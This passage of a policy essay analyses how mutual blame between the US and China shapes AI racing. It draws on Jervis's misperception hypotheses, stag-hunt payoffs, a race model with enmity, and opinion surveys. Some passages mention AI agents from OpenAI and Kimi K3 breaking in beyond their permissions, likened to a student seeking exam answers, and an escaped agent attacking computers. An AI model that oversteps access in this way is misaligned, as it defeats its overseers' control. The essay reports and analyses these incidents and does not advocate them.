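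Some commentators in each country also explain away the other's good behaviour, as Pettigrew described. Remler dismissed Chinese safety policy as an instrument of political control, and the Chinese outlet Leikeji dismissed American companies' disclosures as advertising. Each explanation is partly right, but a person who always explains good behaviour this way can never learn anything good about the other country.

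There are exceptions. Zhong blamed American policy but did not treat the behavior of OpenAI's agents as distinctively American. Zhong charitably compared their break-in to a student looking for the exam answers, and the Chinese outlet 量子位 described Kimi K3 in almost the same way.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, dealt with governments instead of social groups. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, set out 14 hypotheses, and he developed the subject in a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Four of the hypotheses bear on the AI dispute:

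- Decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are.
- They see the other side's behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is.
- They think unwelcome behaviour comes from the other side's own motives, not from a reaction to what they themselves did.
- When they aren't hiding their intentions, they assume that others see those intentions accurately.

The experts in Qi's article show the second tendency when they attribute both sides of the slowdown debate to a single American plan. The House committees made a similar leap when they called the spread of cheap Chinese models "Beijing's AI Playbook", even though a company like Moonshot has its own reasons to give models away.

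The third tendency affects how each side interprets the chip controls. The House chairmen see open release as a bid to make other countries dependent. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that American pressure could itself push Chinese companies towards open models. Chinese experts tend to attribute the controls to an American desire for hegemony, and seldom consider that the Chinese military's interest in AI might worry Americans who don't want to dominate anyone.

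Amodei's promise to keep the American lead may illustrate the fourth, if he thought it obvious that he wanted the lead for safety's sake.

Jervis also warned against calling every such judgment a distortion. Governments have ambiguous evidence and know that a rival may be trying to deceive them, so it is often sensible to interpret new facts in light of what they already believe. Winston Churchill fitted news about the Nazis into his existing theory just as Neville Chamberlain did, and Churchill was right. Jervis added that wrongly trusting a hostile state may do more harm than wrongly suspecting a friendly one. He thought psychologists' findings about individuals should be applied to organisations only with great care.

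Attribution bias is therefore not a reason to reject CAISI's figures. DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of malicious requests in the jailbreaking test, and Lutnick's opinion of China did not affect that result. The theory is more useful for explaining why people judge a whole country by one company's bad result.

### Blame that serves a purpose

Officials and executives may also blame a rival because they benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies have used the threat of China since 2017. That year, Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

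In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI warned of Chinese military AI while winning large Pentagon contracts. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models argued that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

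Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that America stays ahead of China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, wants looser controls so that the world runs on American technology, which is also meant to keep America ahead. Both companies may believe what they say, but each one's view of China supports the policy that suits its business.

Transformer accepts that some people who talk about a race sincerely fear China. It also has a potential conflict of interest, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and has funded several of the organisations that shaped the Biden administration's chip policy. The article discloses the funding and still criticises Amodei.

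It also argues that China's government is not racing towards AGI. China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. This is decent evidence about the state's priorities, but it is less reassuring about the developers. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and by 2026 the best Chinese open models were only four to seven months behind in hacking.

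Complaints about American recklessness help Beijing argue against export controls and present itself to developing countries as the responsible power. Chinese officials and scientists talk about a race too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Wen Gao, who called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in *People's Daily*. It also cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argued that China regulates AI leniently for strategic reasons. The Carnegie Endowment has described China's AI rules as the most burdensome in the world. These descriptions could both be accurate, because a government can tightly control chatbot output while regulating the actions of AI agents leniently.

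Bias and strategy often produce the same accusation, so a single accusation rarely shows which is behind it. Jervis's last hypothesis, that people overlook how evidence for their own theory may fit another theory equally well, applies to anyone interpreting these accusations. Chinese officials reportedly told American counterparts in private that they worried about how the United States regulates its most advanced models, which is some evidence that the complaint is not just propaganda.

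An official who exaggerates for effect still knows what he thinks of the rival and can drop the accusation to make a deal. Someone who has come to believe the accusation is harder to persuade to cooperate. The two governments agreed to set up an incident channel in the same month that Xinhua called America reckless, so the accusations hadn't convinced either one not to negotiate. But politicians who exaggerate can also create believers, since voters and legislators don't know which warnings were only meant for effect.

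### A two-country game

A simple game shows how blame could change a government's decision even if it doesn't change how dangerous the government thinks AI is. Suppose each country can either restrain its developers until they have done the necessary safety work or let them race. The illustrative payoffs below are for one country, and higher numbers are better.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
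|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries, and the worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other races ahead. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate only if the other will.

If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, then restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is above 2/3.

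A government that puts p at 0.8 should choose restraint, because it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. If a year of accusations then persuades it that the rival is greedy or dishonest, and p falls to 0.5, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races. It is no less worried about AI and still thinks mutual restraint would be best, but it no longer expects mutual restraint to happen.

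Blame can also make a government think better of its own developers. If it believes AI accidents come from the other country's bad character, it will see racing at home as safer. Suppose that racing alone now seems worth 3.5 and racing together 3. Racing is then worth 3 + 0.5p, where p is the chance that the rival holds back, and restraint is better only if p is above 6/7 (about 0.86). A government that still puts p at 0.8 would race, although its opinion of the rival's intentions has not changed.

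Blame might also encourage restraint. A government that believes its rival is reckless may conclude that a race between the two would end in disaster, and so value mutual racing at 0. Racing is then worth 3p, which is less than the 4p from restraint whenever p is above zero. Restraint is the better choice even if the rival will probably race, because joining in would gain nothing.

An accusation of recklessness can support either racing or restraint, depending on whether getting ahead would protect anyone from the rival's mistakes. Getting ahead might protect against a military threat, since a stronger army can deter a weaker one. It is much less clear that it would protect against loss of control, because a better American model would not by itself stop an escaped Chinese agent from attacking American computers. Better defences would help, and a lead might help to build them, but fixing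 the flaws that such an agent could use would also help.

The game leaves out people who think winning alone is the best outcome. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests a payoff above 4 for racing alone. If that payoff is 5, racing is better at every value of p, even if mutual racing is worth 0. The rival's trustworthiness then doesn't matter, so neither blame nor reassurance would affect the decision.

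The belief that a country racing alone may lose control of its own AI could still affect it. That belief would lower the 5, perhaps to well below 4. So it matters a great deal whether people attribute the danger to the technology or to the rival. People who think the technology itself is hard to control have a reason to worry about winning, while those who blame Chinese censorship or American greed can expect victory to solve the problem.

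### Enmity and information in race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a more detailed model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The winner's safety level, s, is the probability that no disaster occurs. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning safely is worth 1.

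The model's measure of hostility is enmity, e. If a rival wins safely, a team gets a payoff of 1 − e. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and when e = 1, a safe victory for the rival is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ with a safety level of s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be roughly s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it stays behind. It will stay behind as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e, capped at 1.

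With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity doubles to 0.8 while the technology and everyone's skill stay the same, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

Amodei is right that a longer lead gives the leader room to be careful. But under the formula, if his plan's chip restrictions raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and also raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, safety stays at 0.5. Nobody knows how much the real restrictions change either number.

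Enmity in this model is about which side wins, not which side is careless. For example, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu fears a world in which Anthropic controls the best AI, and Amodei fears Chinese drones. Both fears would remain even if every system worked perfectly. Accusations of carelessness matter in the model only indirectly, by making the other side seem more hateful.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grew as teams learned more about one another's capabilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that this does not always hold, because rivals that discover they are far apart can relax, while those that discover they are close cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough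 to win.

On this account, CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind could have calmed American developers, and the British finding that the gap in hacking was four to seven months could have alarmed them. Their reaction would also depend on how decisive they thought a lead of a few months was, and "Whoever wins AI, wins" describes a race about as decisive as possible.

Those results are about capability. Information about safety could have a different effect, since learning that a rival keeps its agents contained should raise p in the simple game. Independent inspections might provide that information, but accusations don't.

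People in a laboratory behave somewhat as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), by researchers including a group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind led to unsafe choices, as did a taste for risk. The researchers concluded that policy should reduce competitive pressure and encourage cooperation. However, the participants were not making decisions for countries, and they were responding to a rival's actual behaviour, whereas blame in the press may give a false impression of it.

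*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University likewise wrote in an essay for the university's security centre that the language of a race deepens mistrust just when cooperation is most needed.

A remark made in 2025 offers limited direct evidence that American rhetoric can weaken Chinese caution about AI. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for a conference when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but the effect it describes does not depend on anyone misjudging the technology.

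### Survey evidence on race framing

None of the available survey experiments directly tests whether blaming a rival's recklessness changes concern about loss of control. The closest is an experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe describe in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It was part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

All respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a security official on the need to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

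Only the Musk article had much effect. Agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was 27% lower among its readers, according to GovAI. The nationalist article changed little, but that doesn't establish that race rhetoric is harmless. The people who read no article had also just been told about an arms race, so the experiment can't show how they would have answered if they hadn't been. Hawking's similar warning oddly had little effect, and a replication would make the Musk result more convincing.

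Many respondents saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Of those who wanted to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted more military investment. When GovAI asked how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on particular problems, the highest average estimate was 48%, for making sure AI systems share human values. That is well below the 2/3 needed in the game above, although believing that the two countries can cooperate is different from believing that the other country will hold back.

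Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a larger shift in a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults. Support for developing AI-enabled weapons was 39%, but it rose to 53% if another country was developing them. The headline names China, but the scenario as Axios describes it mentions only "another country". The 14-point rise is what we would expect from the game when people learn that a rival is racing. But the evidence is about weapons, and about what the rival is doing rather than whether it is careless.

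In other surveys, researchers measure opinions without trying to change them. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 38% of 2,000 Americans rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at the highest possible level. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND inferred that this worry comes from people's views of China rather than fears about AI. If so, politicians can't treat public alarm about Chinese AI as support for safety rules.

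Fear of AI doesn't always make people want less of it, either. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. They expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of military AI, but found that they were more supportive. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary. The racing government in the game thinks the same way, though a correlation can't show that rivalry was the respondents' reason.

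On civilian regulation, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who see AI as riskier more strongly prefer safety over innovation. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international collaboration on rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese and American publics are thus among the less enthusiastic about an international agreement, although their countries most need one. The survey did not test whether mutual blame contributed to this.

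One small experiment points towards the more hopeful version of the game. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of the forum LessWrong estimated the chances of four kinds of US–China cooperation. About half of them first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough. The tentative result is that thinking about a crisis may make cooperation seem more likely. Each group had only around 20 people, all from one online community, so the experiment is at most a reason to run a proper study.

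Such a study could give people the same account of an escaped agent and vary two details: whether the developer was American or Chinese, and whether the account blamed the company's haste or the difficulty of controlling such systems. Researchers would then ask how likely a similar accident was at home, whether the other country would honour an agreement to restrain its developers, and whether their own country should sign one. The first two answers correspond roughly to the value of racing and p in the game, so the results would show whether blame changes one, both or neither. The researchers would need respondents in both countries, preferably including some officials, because officials have to make the decision.
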